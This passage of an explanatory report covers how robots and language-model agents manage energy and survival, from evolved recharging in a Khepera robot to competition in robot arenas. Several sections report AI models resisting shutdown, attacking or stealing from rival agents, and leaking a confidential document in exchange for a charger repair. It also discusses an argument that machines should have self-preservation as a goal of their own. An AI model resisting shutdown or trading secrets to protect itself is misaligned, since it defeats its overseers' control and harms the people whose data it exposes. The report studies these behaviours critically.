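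They also show that a robot should leave the charger before it is fully charged when its work loses value quickly. Full charges worked best in Notomista and Egerstedt's simulation, but later work there was worth as much as earlier work, so all that mattered was having fewer interruptions.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning treats energy as a need instead of a cost. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that lead to more reward, which is a number that its designer defines. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within a narrow range. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two in a theory of animal behaviour that others have since used for artificial agents. They define a "drive", D, as the distance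 between the body's present state and a set point, and reward as the amount by which an action reduces it:

reward = D before − D after

If a battery has a set point of 80 per cent and D is simply the difference in percentage points between its charge and the set point, charging from 50 to 80 gives a reward of 30. Charging on to 100 gives a reward of −20, because it takes the battery past the set point.

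Keramati and Gutkin's full formula raises the differences to a power, so that food is more rewarding to a hungry animal. If D is the square of the difference, charging from 20 to 30 per cent gives a reward of 1,100, while charging from 70 to 80 gives 100. Their simulated agents also learned to start warming themselves at a signal that regularly came before a drop in body temperature. A robot might learn in the same way to charge before a long trip.

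They prove that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set point, if it values early rewards more than late ones. Without that preference, only the first and last states matter, so a robot that nearly emptied its battery and then recharged would score the same as one that stayed close to 80 per cent throughout. Even with the preference, the proof does not guarantee that the battery will stay above a minimum, because it covers only total deviation.

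### What the robot does with a full battery

The difference between a constraint and a goal is clearest when the robot has enough energy. Notomista and Egerstedt (2018) considered robots that are "programmed to do nothing" except what their constraints require. The program minimises the size of the motor command, subject to one constraint for survival and one for the task. If the engineer deletes the task constraint, a robot with enough charge will stand still until its energy margin gets small.

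Suppose the designer instead gives the robot one point for every watt-hour it takes in. This reward has no upper bound. When its battery is full, the robot can drive in circles to drain it and then recharge for more points. It can also gain points by attaching more batteries, if it is able to, and by staying at a charger that another robot needs.

With a homeostatic reward, the robot gains nothing by draining its battery in order to recharge it. It loses 30 points when the battery falls from 80 to 50 per cent, and regains the same 30 when it recharges to 80. If it values early rewards more, the cycle leaves it worse off, because the loss comes first. The set point works much like a constraint here, although the designer has written it as a goal.

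The two still differ when the need for energy conflicts with another goal. If a designer adds a large enough reward for work to the homeostatic reward, it can outweigh the penalty for a low battery. Notomista and Egerstedt warned in 2018 that robots designed to balance energy against other aims may give up survival for a short-term reward unless they are carefully tuned. The constraint-based programs don't let the robot go below its minimum energy level, however much useful work it could do. A constraint limits how much energy the robot seeks, but it also makes the robot less likely to trade energy for other goals when it is running low. This would be the wrong design for a rescue robot that could save someone with its last few watt-hours.

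### A stake in its own condition

In all these designs, an engineer decides that the robot's energy matters. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that it should matter to the machine. They point out that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as an overarching goal of its own. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they propose machines that sense threats to their existence and regulate themselves as living things do, with an "artificial equivalent of feeling" to guide their behaviour.

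*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) makes part of this idea concrete by giving its simulated agents a "vulnerable" body, so that an agent in poor condition is less able to look after itself. A robot whose motors weaken as its battery drains would be vulnerable in this sense, and would do well to recharge early.

The best argument for the proposal is that engineers can only write constraints for dangers they have thought of. A robot that monitored its condition more generally might respond to a danger nobody had listed, but it would have to learn how. Wawerla (2010) argues in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* that trial and error during a robot's lifetime is unsuitable for this, because one serious mistake about energy ends that lifetime. The robot would need to do most of its learning beforehand in simulation, where it would again meet mainly the dangers its designers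 had included.

Regulation also probably doesn't amount to feeling. A thermostat keeps a room near a set point, and few people think it feels cold. The homeostatic formula subtracts one number from another, and making the robot's body more vulnerable changes those numbers but doesn't show that the robot experiences anything. A robot can get to its charger without feelings, though Man and Damasio may be right that feelings serve this purpose in animals.

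An owner might not want such a machine either. McFarland, as quoted by Wawerla, reserved the word "autonomous" for agents with enough motivation and cognition of their own that an outsider cannot learn enough to control them. A robot can supply its own energy without being autonomous in this sense. The Mars Exploration Rovers got their power from the sun but moved only when mission control told them to. For most jobs, it is better to have a robot that supplies its own energy but stays under outside control, and a survival constraint provides this. A goal of self-preservation would be riskier, especially if the designer counted being switched off as a threat.

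### What the programs leave out

These programs work with charge, distance, speed, power use and a few fixed limits, none of which is a concept of death. Even the minimum energy level often has a more ordinary purpose. Notomista and Egerstedt set it above zero partly because deep discharge damages the battery. *Control Barrier Functions* uses the same mathematics to keep a car in its lane and a Segway upright after a kick, which doesn't imply that the Segway fears falling.

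Even a homeostatic agent that learns to go to the charger needs only a number for the value of that action, not an idea of what would happen to it otherwise. According to *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a task is an observer's description of what an agent's behaviour achieves, and the agent need not represent it internally. The forum post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot with a simple program for shooting at blue things, and argues that we go wrong as soon as we call it a "blue-minimizing robot".

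These systems also lack rivals. In the hospital simulation, other robots affect charging only by making the queue longer. In the tests in *Control Barrier Functions*, the program represents other robots as moving positions from which a robot must keep a minimum distance, and two of the robots serve only as obstacles. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling* receive information about a partner's internal condition only when the designers add it to their inputs.

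None of the energy rules includes people, so a robot following one has no reason to harm them or to make way for them. If someone is standing between the robot and its charger, the distance-aware rule only makes the robot allow for a longer route. An engineer who wants the robot to stop for people, or to leave a socket free for a medical device, must write a separate constraint and decide whether it takes priority over keeping the battery charged.

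## Do robots learn to protect themselves without being told to?

Engineers deliberately program some robots to protect themselves, but robots can also develop this behavior without being told to. In Switzerland in the 1990s, a small wheeled robot evolved over many generations to recharge before its battery ran out, although its designers scored it only for moving fast and keeping away from walls. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now also control robots and simulated creatures. Some have attacked rivals for energy, abandoned dangerous tasks or interfered when people tried to switch them off. The causes of this behavior are much harder to establish than in the small robot's case.

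### Scoring a robot for speed

Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada described the Swiss experiment in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996). They used a Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot that is 55 millimetres across, weighs 70 grams and detects walls with eight infrared sensors. They put it in an empty 40 by 45 centimetre arena in a dark room, with a small tower of lamps in one corner. They painted the floor under the lamps black to represent a charger. The robot could sense the light, the black floor and its battery level.

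The robot drew its power from a cable, and its battery was simulated. A computer counted down a charge that lasted 50 movements, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly when the robot was on the black floor. The Khepera's real battery ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge. With that battery, the experiment would have taken about six years instead of ten days.

A small neural network steered the robot. It multiplied the sensor readings by numbers called weights and combined the results to set the speed of each wheel. Floreano and Mondada began with a population of random sets of weights, and each set controlled the robot for one turn. To make the next generation, the computer made more copies of the sets with higher scores, mixed the copies in pairs, and made small random changes to them. The weights stayed fixed during a turn, so all the improvement came from selection between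 generations.

For each movement, the robot earned

score = V × (1 − i)

where V is the speed of its wheels and i is the reading of the most active wall sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The computer added up these scores and divided the total by 150, the largest number of movements allowed in a turn. Movements on the black floor earned nothing, so charging actually cost the robot points.

Recharging still raised the final score because a turn ended when the battery was empty. Suppose two robots each gain 0.6 for every movement off the black floor. One never recharges, so it stops after 50 movements with a total of 30 and a final score of 0.2. The other recharges in time and completes all 150 movements. Even if it spends six of them on the black floor, its total is 86.4 and its final score is about 0.58.

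After 240 generations, the best robot drove around at nearly full speed and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left, less than two seconds before the battery would have run out. Floreano and Mondada also started it from four places at equal distances from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the black floor, and with 12 per cent charge it drove straight to it. When they switched off the lamps, the robot drove much as usual until its charge had fallen to about a third. It then circled in the middle of the arena, probably searching for the light.

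The evolved robot turned back early enough to reach the charger, as a survival program that accounts for distance does, but it left itself almost no spare energy. The scoring rewarded this because every extra movement away from the charger earned points, and nothing in the empty arena could delay the robot's return.

A second run with different starting weights produced similar behaviour in 150 generations. When the arena contained obstacles from the beginning, the robot did not learn to recharge regularly. Floreano and Mondada then tried adding obstacles once the robot had learned to find the charger, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robots could reach it from only a few starting positions.

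Nobody had told the robot to recharge, but its designers had given it a battery sensor, marked the charger with a lamp, and ended its turn when the battery was empty. Because of that last rule, a robot that recharged had more time to earn points. If every robot had received 150 movements regardless of its battery, selection would not have favoured recharging. Recharging was thus instrumental, favoured by selection as a means to a higher score. A robot that had already evolved to recharge would still drive to the charger if the rule were removed, because its weights would be the same.

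### Robots run by language models

A language model learns to predict the next words in enormous amounts of text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions. It can run a robot by choosing commands such as "drive", "take a photo" or "dock" based on camera images. Its training usually has nothing to do with batteries, so any self-protection must come from another source.

Researchers have recently tested whether such models let people switch them off. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent a shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. According to BlueDot, Google DeepMind researchers had attributed Palisade's earlier results with software agents to ambiguous instructions. However, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter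 et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to. The newest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), found that seven more recent models nearly always stopped when asked to during programming work, though none did so in every scenario.

A faulty charging dock led to a stranger incident at the company Andon Labs. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had used language models to control a small wheeled robot built on a base from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the longest of the six tasks, the robot had 15 minutes to fetch butter from the kitchen, deliver it to someone's desk, wait for the person to take it and return to its dock.

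The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts at the six tasks. Three people who steered the same robot using a web page averaged 95 per cent. No model completed the task in which the person had moved away from the place marked on the map. In another task, Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived, without waiting for anyone to take it. The instructions had included returning to charge, so this is not evidence that the model was protecting the battery unprompted. Each model had only five attempts at each task, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the scores are a poor guide to what robots can do now.

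The incident happened while the company was still developing the test. The battery was running low, the dock had stopped working, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the order to redock. At first it responded sensibly, reporting that the battery was at 19 per cent and suggesting that someone check the dock's power and remove any obstacles. After about twenty more failures, it was writing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety" and a musical about the dock, to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

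The model had been told to dock, so it had reason to keep trying whether or not it cared about the battery. The pages that look like panic also read like a parody of a robot in distress, and they include a line from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. After repeated failures, the model may simply have continued the exchange as a joke. None of the later text helped to charge the robot, whereas the plain request for someone to check the dock might have. Andon Labs could not reproduce the outburst with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis as the failures went on.

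The company then tested whether a low battery could make a model misbehave. It led the models to believe that the charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have recognised the document as confidential. GPT-5 would not send one but gave the laptop's location. The company did not make the same request to a robot with a full battery, so the test can't show whether the threat of losing power made any difference.

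### Simulated agents that need energy

Researchers can repeat an energy shortage many more times in a simulation than with a broken dock. They have run several such simulations in 2026, although none seems to directly replicate the 2025 study with the boldest claim about a survival instinct.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes groups of five agents, each run by a language model, that share a fishery. They can fine one another for taking too many fish, transfer resources or expel a member. When there were too few fish to keep everyone alive, the agents sacrificed others and sometimes themselves. How likely they were to do so depended on how severe the shortage was and on a single sentence of framing. They were much less likely to expel anyone if the group had already stored resources.

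Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use up energy. Five small language models each spent energy on every token, a word or piece of a word, that they generated:

cost = 0.015 × T × √S

Here T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model. A model of size 4 used about 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and a model of size 9 used about 45. The agents earned energy by answering exam questions, 200 units for an easy one and 800 for a hard one. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some.

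The instructions made survival every agent's main motivation, so this simulation cannot show whether agents develop a survival drive without being told to. But it does show how easily another goal can override that drive. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own energy in half the runs and the group's total energy in the other half.

| | Maximise own energy | Maximise the group's energy |
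|---|---|---|
| Share of Gemma's actions that were donations | 0% | 29% |
| Runs in which Gemma shut down | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average rounds active, Qwen3-8B (size 8) | 14.0 of 30 | 19.2 of 30 |
| Average rounds active, Qwen3.5-9B (size 9) | 5.2 of 30 | 10.4 of 30 |

Gemma, one of the small models, kept the larger ones running by donating energy, and sometimes ran out itself. It may have misjudged how much it could spare, so these donations were not necessarily deliberate sacrifices. Hansen and colleagues also gave the agents a way to sabotage the questions others were trying to answer, which used little energy. Only one model did this, four times in total, and only when the agents were competing.

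Attacking others does not necessarily help an agent survive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), where agents know how much energy and time they have left, two agents repeatedly stole energy from each other, and one described its theft as self-defence. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes five simulated societies that a start-up ran, each with a different model. The society run by Grok committed 180 crimes and died out within four days.

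Masumori and Ikegami (2025) argued in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* that training on human text gives language models "survival-oriented heuristics". Their agents occupied a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and gained 50 from each source of food. It could give energy to a neighbour, kill it and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. An agent died if its energy fell below zero.

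The agents had no instructions to survive or reproduce. In a run with plenty of food and no attacks or sharing, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced, and their population grew exponentially for 200 steps. In longer runs that allowed up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared a lot and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and shared little.

Masumori and Ikegami's prompt was not entirely neutral. They listed reproduction among a few possible actions and told agents that they could "attack and kill" others for their energy. At each step, an agent also saw the names of its parent and descendants and the number of steps it had survived, and had to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami tried milder phrases for the attack and got similar behaviour, but the rest of the prompt still described a struggle for life.

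They then tested eight models under harsher conditions. In one test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units each and no food. In another, an agent was told to collect treasure, but the route crossed poison that would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked after one sentence called it a game | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
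| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably six trials for each model and condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six when the sentence about a game was added. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

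When the route had no poison, all the models except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time, so the poison clearly changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result for GPT-4o-mini is less informative because it obeyed only half the time even on the safe route.

If the models had a general survival instinct, the same ones should both attack other agents and avoid the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and never refused the poisoned route. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused that route, yet when it was starving beside another agent, it never attacked and shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. With no food on the grid, taking a neighbour's 20 units would have kept an attacker alive for at most about 20 more steps, even if it stood still.

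### Why a language model might protect itself

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely. They could not confidently extend any study's results to real use. Even where the behaviour is real, it could have several causes.

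A model might protect itself because survival helps with its task, as it does with most tasks. The Khepera's self-protection evolved over many generations, but a language model might work out that survival is useful during a single task. The Energy Society fits this explanation fairly well, since its agents kept their energy when they were working for themselves and gave some away when that seemed to help the group. The poisoned route fits less well, because an agent that stayed out of the poison survived but failed to collect the treasure. The task gave it a reason to survive only if it expected to find another way to the treasure.

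Masumori and Ikegami favour the explanation that models imitate human text, and it accounts better for the effects of wording. People generally try to stay alive, and so do the characters they write about. A prompt full of dying, killing and descendants may lead a model to continue that kind of story, and a sentence about a game may lead it to continue a different kind. The framing sentence in the fishery simulation had a similar effect.

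In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on short replies that defended the model's continued operation, for example because a shutdown would leave work unfinished. The models then showed self-preserving behaviour in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. This makes it more plausible that models learn to protect themselves by imitating text, but those replies were written for the purpose, and ordinary training text may have a much weaker effect. Imitation could still be dangerous, because a robot that pushes someone away from a socket does the same harm whether it values its survival or is imitating a story about a desperate robot.

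Some apparent self-protection may come from unclear instructions. The treasure prompt contained an instruction to go north within 20 steps and a warning that the poison would soon kill the agents, but no indication of which mattered more. Many people would take such a warning as a reason to stop. In Palisade's simulated trials with the robot dog, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not end it, which suggests that ambiguity is only part of the explanation.

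Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of a test at a time while keeping its energy rules the same.

| Change to the test | If survival helps with the task | If the model imitates human text | If the instructions are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes its task before the threat appears | Self-protection should stop | It should continue | It may continue |
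| Neutral terms replace "die" and "kill" | It should continue | It should weaken | It should continue |
| The instructions say clearly that shutdown comes first | It may continue | It may continue | It should stop |

The most revealing result would be an agent that still protected itself after all three changes, especially if doing so meant giving up something, such as points it had already earned. Even then, it might be acting only from habit, as the evolved Khepera did. Exposing the agent to an unfamiliar danger would help distinguish habit from a more general concern for survival. The Khepera responded to a low battery reading but would have done nothing about a loose wheel. An agent that valued its survival should try to deal with any threat it understood, including one that wasn't covered in its training or instructions.

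## What happens when robots compete for energy and pass on their designs?

When robots share a limited energy supply, each robot's behaviour affects how much the others get. Two robots with the same hardware and program can end up with very unequal shares. If robots also pass on their programs or designs, the versions that collect more energy or meet more robots can spread. Researchers have studied both effects since the 1990s, but much of the evolution has taken place in simulation.

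### A charger and its competitors

In the mid-1990s Luc Steels, who studied artificial intelligence in Brussels, and David McFarland revived Grey Walter's experiments with self-recharging robots. Steels explained in the magazine Cabinet that they added competitors and a need to work, both of which Walter's tortoises had lacked.

The Brussels team's small wheeled robots roamed an arena with a single charging station under a blue light. Boxes around the arena held yellow lamps that drew current from the same supply as the station. When all the lamps were fully lit, they left too little energy for a robot to recharge. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again. The team called the lamps "parasites" in the 1995 catalogue of the festival Ars Electronica. The team could set how hard the robots had to work by adjusting how much energy the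 lamps used and how fast they brightened again.

The robots' knocking on boxes comes from several simple behaviours, not a dedicated routine. In *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, Steels describes how these behaviours all run at once, with their effects on the motors added together. One steers the robot towards yellow light, and another makes it back away from anything it touches. In front of a lit box, the robot drives at the lamp, hits the box, backs off and repeats this until the light is too dim to attract it. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* points out that the robots therefore adapt to the strength of a lamp, although no line of the program sets the number of knocks.

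Recharging worked in a similar way. The lower a robot's battery, the more strongly the blue light attracted it. Current flowing into the battery cancelled the robot's normal forward speed, so it stood still. When the battery was nearly full or the lamps were drawing too much power, the current weakened and the robot drove off. If the robot still needed energy but the station could supply little, the yellow lamps attracted it more strongly.

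The team wanted an arena in which no robot could survive without a partner to keep the lamps dim while it charged. Yet the paper reports that the system worked with either one robot or two. Steels doesn't explain the difference, but the experimenters could adjust how much energy the lamps drew, which may have determined whether a robot needed a partner.

### From equal shares to two to one

With two robots in the arena, one charged while the other knocked on boxes. When the working robot ran low, it drove to the station and pushed its partner out. The team could not fix the timing in advance because batteries vary and change with age, so each robot adjusted how long it worked. If it found too little energy at the station, it worked longer next time, and if plenty was left after it charged, it worked a little less.

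The robots settled into taking turns and did nearly equal amounts of work. Later, one robot pushed the boxes for twice as long as the other and almost ran out of energy, while its partner roamed the arena and pushed only occasionally.

Steels attributes this to chance and feedback. Finding and hitting a box is difficult, so eventually one robot, R1, frees less energy than usual. R2 then finds the station short of energy and works longer on its next turn. R1 finds more energy than it needs and works less, which leaves R2 short again.

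A simplified version of the rule makes the effect easier to see. Let w₁ and w₂ be the minutes each robot works per round, and let F be the amount of work by its partner that gives a robot just enough energy. If k is how strongly the robots react, then

new w₁ = w₁ + k × (F − w₂)

new w₂ = w₂ + k × (F − w₁)

Adding the two lines shows that the total moves back towards 2F after a disturbance, while subtracting them shows that the difference between the robots' working times grows by a factor of 1 + k every round. For example, if F is 10 minutes, k is 0.1 and R1 once works 9 minutes instead of 10, then twenty rounds later R1 works about 6.6 minutes and R2 about 13.3.

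The rule keeps the energy supply steady, but it makes the shares unequal because a robot that finds too little energy works harder for its partner. In this simplified version, the gap would keep growing until R1 did nothing. Steels describes a two-to-one ratio as a second stable state, so something in the real arena must have stopped the gap from growing, perhaps the limits of R2's battery.

If the rule were reversed, so that each robot worked less after finding less energy, the shares would even out, but any shortage would make both robots work less and the supply would fail. Steels asks whether the robots would need an outside controller or a way to track each other's work. Neither robot had information about its partner's effort, and neither could attack or share, options researchers have given language-model agents under scarcity. One robot exploited the other only in the sense that it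 ended up doing less work.

Steels does not say how many runs there were, and the technical paper does not report the drift, so it is hard to know how often the drift occurred. The mechanism is still convincing because it follows from the rule the robots used. Steels concludes only that inequality can develop under fair rules and equal starting conditions.

### Who pays for the work?

Andreas Birk, who worked on the Brussels arena, studied when robots would cooperate in it. One version of the arena also had a "head", a camera on a swivelling mount. It could see far more than the mobile robots but could not drive to the charging station, so it depended on cooperation with them.

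Birk and his colleague Wiernik modelled the arena as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. Knocking on a box uses one robot's energy and frees energy for all of them. If a spell of knocking uses 3 units and frees 4, which two robots share equally, each robot's gain or loss is as follows.

| | Partner works | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
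| **Robot works** | +1 | −1 |
| **Robot idles** | +2 | 0 |

A robot is one unit better off idling, whatever its partner does. Yet each robot gains one unit if both work and nothing if both idle. The problem gets worse in a larger group, because if ten robots shared the 4 units, the one that had spent 3 would get back only 0.4.

The payoff of zero for two idle robots is too high for the Brussels arena, where both would eventually have run out of energy and stopped. If that outcome counts as −5, a robot with an idle partner does better to work, even at a loss. The overworked robot was in roughly this position. Birk's later papers examined how cooperation and trust might evolve in such groups, with up to 25 agents in one case.

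Cooperation can pay in another way if robots inherit their programs. In biology, Hamilton's rule holds that a costly act of help can spread when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r measures how closely related the two are. In the table, working costs a robot one unit compared with idling and gives its partner two. Working would therefore spread if r were above 0.5, as it would be between robots with identical programs, but not between unrelated ones.

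Swiss researchers tested Hamilton's rule on small robots that pushed food objects to a collection area and could keep the reward or share it. According to Scientific American's *Robots Evolve to Look Out for Their Own*, sharing evolved over 500 generations, most strongly in groups of close relatives, and the rule correctly predicted how closely related the robots had to be for sharing to evolve. The researchers removed the robots that failed to collect food, so selection did not result from robots running out of energy.

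### Which type of robot displaces the other?

The Brussels robots were built alike. If two types of robot with different needs share one energy source, the simplest prediction comes from what ecologists call a consumer-resource model. It follows the amount of energy available, E, and the number of robots of each type, N₁ and N₂:

change in E per hour = S − (a₁N₁ + a₂N₂) × E

change in Nᵢ per hour = g × Nᵢ × (aᵢE − mᵢ)

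S is the energy that flows in each hour. A robot of type i collects a fraction aᵢ of the available energy each hour and needs mᵢ to keep running. The constant g converts surplus energy into new robots and a shortage into losses.

A population holds steady when each robot collects exactly the energy it needs, which happens when the supply E equals mᵢ/aᵢ. The type with the lower m/a can survive on a smaller supply than the other type. Its population grows until the supply falls to its own m/a, which is too little to sustain the other type, and that type dies out.

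One robot might need only 40 watts but find energy slowly, while another needs 50 watts but collects twice as large a fraction of the energy supply.

| | Frugal robot | Quick robot |
|---|---|---|
| Needs per hour | 40 watt-hours | 50 watt-hours |
| Collects per hour | 2.5% of what is available | 5% of what is available |
| Breaks even when the supply holds | 1,600 watt-hours | 1,000 watt-hours |
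| Robots that 5,000 watt-hours an hour can support | 125 | 100 |

On their own, the frugal robots would settle at a population of 125, with 1,600 watt-hours available. If a few quick robots arrived, each would collect 80 watt-hours an hour and need only 50, so they would multiply. Once they had drawn the supply down to 1,000 watt-hours, each frugal robot would collect 25 watt-hours an hour but need 40, so the frugal robots would eventually disappear, leaving 100 quick ones.

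The type that can persist with the least energy left in its surroundings therefore wins, even though in this case it uses more power than the loser. The arena supports fewer machines after the change than before.

The prediction assumes that both types use the same source, that conditions stay constant, and that the robots affect one another only by using up energy. Two sources, such as sunlight and wall sockets, could support two types. The Brussels robots broke the last assumption when they pushed each other out of the charger. Robots that give energy away would break it too. TU Darmstadt's *CapBot presented at ICRA 2025* (2025) describes CapBot, a swarm robot that has no battery and can share energy with others on the move.

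Competition for energy can change the mix of robots only if those that get more energy also leave more successors. The model therefore does not apply to most robot fleets, because people decide how many robots of each type to buy, and often a program allocates the charging as well. For example, Cyber-Physical Systems Lab's *Enabling Symbiosis in Multi-Robot Systems via MARL* (2025) simulates a warehouse with two charging stations where one planner manages the robots' tasks and energy.

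### Cyber Rodents

The first step towards such succession was selection inside a single robot. In *Discovering the Competitors* (1996), Steels used a model of the Brussels arena in which a selection mechanism generated and tested variations of one robot's control processes, without passing anything to other robots. The robot had to learn that it must fight the lamps to stay viable.

Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and Stefan Elfwing studied inheritance between robots they called Cyber Rodents. MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* describes a 22-centimetre robot with wheels, a camera and infrared ports. The robots could recharge from battery packs in the arena and copy programs or data to each other by infrared. The group works at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, which calls this copying "reproduction in software" on its *Adaptive Systems Group* page.

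Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, had too few robots for a normal evolving population, so they had each robot host a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. Two agents mated by exchanging their genotypes, the inherited numbers that shaped their control programs. The more energy an agent had when it mated, the more likely it was to produce an offspring in its own robot's group. Each offspring was a new program for an existing robot. The researchers evolved the programs in simulation and then transferred the results to two real robots.

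Under this arrangement, an agent has to balance looking for batteries, which improves its chances at each mating, against looking for mates, which gives it more matings. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) simulated 1,000 generations to see how agents would evolve to balance the two. Groups of four robots shared an arena 2.5 metres square with 4 to 16 batteries. Each agent lived for 288 seconds and learned from scratch how to forage, wait and mate. It inherited five numbers that determined when it did each of these, along with settings that guided its learning.

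The robots differed in what they did when they saw a battery and the back of another robot at the same time. "Foragers" always went for the battery. "Trackers" that had enough energy waited for the other robot to turn round, because robots could mate only face to face. Of 70 populations, 33 ended up with foragers, 28 with trackers and 9 with a mixture. The populations lived in seven environments with different numbers of batteries, and in four of these a mixed population had the most offspring.

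To find out why the mixture lasted, Elfwing and Doya varied the proportions of foragers and trackers in one mixed population. Foragers did best when they were rare. A forager mated about 10 times in its life when there were no trackers, but almost 13 times when trackers made up seven-eighths of the population, because a tracker was usually waiting for it. When about a quarter of the population were foragers, both types had the same number of offspring. Above that share, foragers had fewer offspring than trackers, which would bring their share back down.

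Two types of robot therefore lived off the same batteries without one displacing the other. The consumer-resource model predicts otherwise, but it leaves out mating, and these robots were one another's mates as well as competitors. So the result doesn't refute the model, though it shows that an interaction like mating can easily overturn its prediction. The number of batteries in the arena, which the model would treat as central, had no clear effect on which strategies evolved.

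OIST's *Look Who's Evolving Now* reports that the evolution itself ran on a computer because hundreds of generations would have taken too long with real robots.

Doya (2019) later argued that developers should let agents acquire the ability to survive and reproduce before giving them specific tasks. This order makes sense for studying how behaviour evolves, but less sense for building a robot to do a job, because selection for survival and reproduction does not by itself make a program useful or easy to control.

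### Programs that spread without a score

The Cyber Rodents' designers still wrote a rule that turned energy into offspring. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, left that out too. Every robot in their system repeats the same cycle:

1. It runs one control program for a fixed period and continually broadcasts a copy to any robot close by.
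2. It stores the programs that it receives from others.
3. At the end of the period, it deletes its own program.
4. It picks one of the stored programs at random, changes it slightly and starts again. If it has received none, it stands still until one arrives.

The review *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* describes a general recipe in which each robot calculates its own performance. Bredeche and colleagues' robots don't do this, and they choose at random in step 4. Selection still occurs, because a program that brings its robot near many others ends up in more of their lists. A program whose robot stops early or sits in a corner reaches few lists and soon disappears.

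This works only if the robots don't all meet. If every robot received every program, all programs would have the same chance of being passed on, and the population would change only at random.

In simulation, Bredeche and colleagues ran 100 agents for 75 generations with no need for energy, then switched to a world in which they had to find food. There were 2,000 food items worth 100 units of energy each, and an active agent used one unit per time step. The more agents were active, the longer the food took to grow back. With N active agents, for N between 50 and 100, an item returned after 72N − 3,200 steps, so the food could support them only if

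2,000 × 100 / (72N − 3,200) ≥ N

The largest whole number that satisfies this is 79. Even perfectly coordinated agents could not have kept all 100 going.

The number of active agents fell sharply after the switch, then recovered as the few programs that worked in the new conditions spread. The population died out in 3 of 100 runs. Later programs sent their agents on longer trips, which kept them from getting stuck where the food had run out. Under some conditions, these programs also steered agents towards food. To test whether this was adaptation, the team put programs from ten different generations into one population and switched off mutation. In more than 1,000 such contests, programs from later generations tended to spread to more agents.

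On average, the evolved agents collected only about as much energy as they used, probably because gathering more would have left less time near other agents. Starvation was milder than in nature. An agent that ran out of energy lost its program, but the simulation refilled its battery at the end of the generation, and the agent could then receive another program.

Bredeche and colleagues then tested real robots, using up to 20 e-pucks, each about 7 centimetres across, in an arena of 2.8 by 2.3 metres. A spot at one end of the arena served as a "sun", and a camera system gave the robots its direction and distance. The sun provided no energy or other direct benefit, and the arena had no food or charger.

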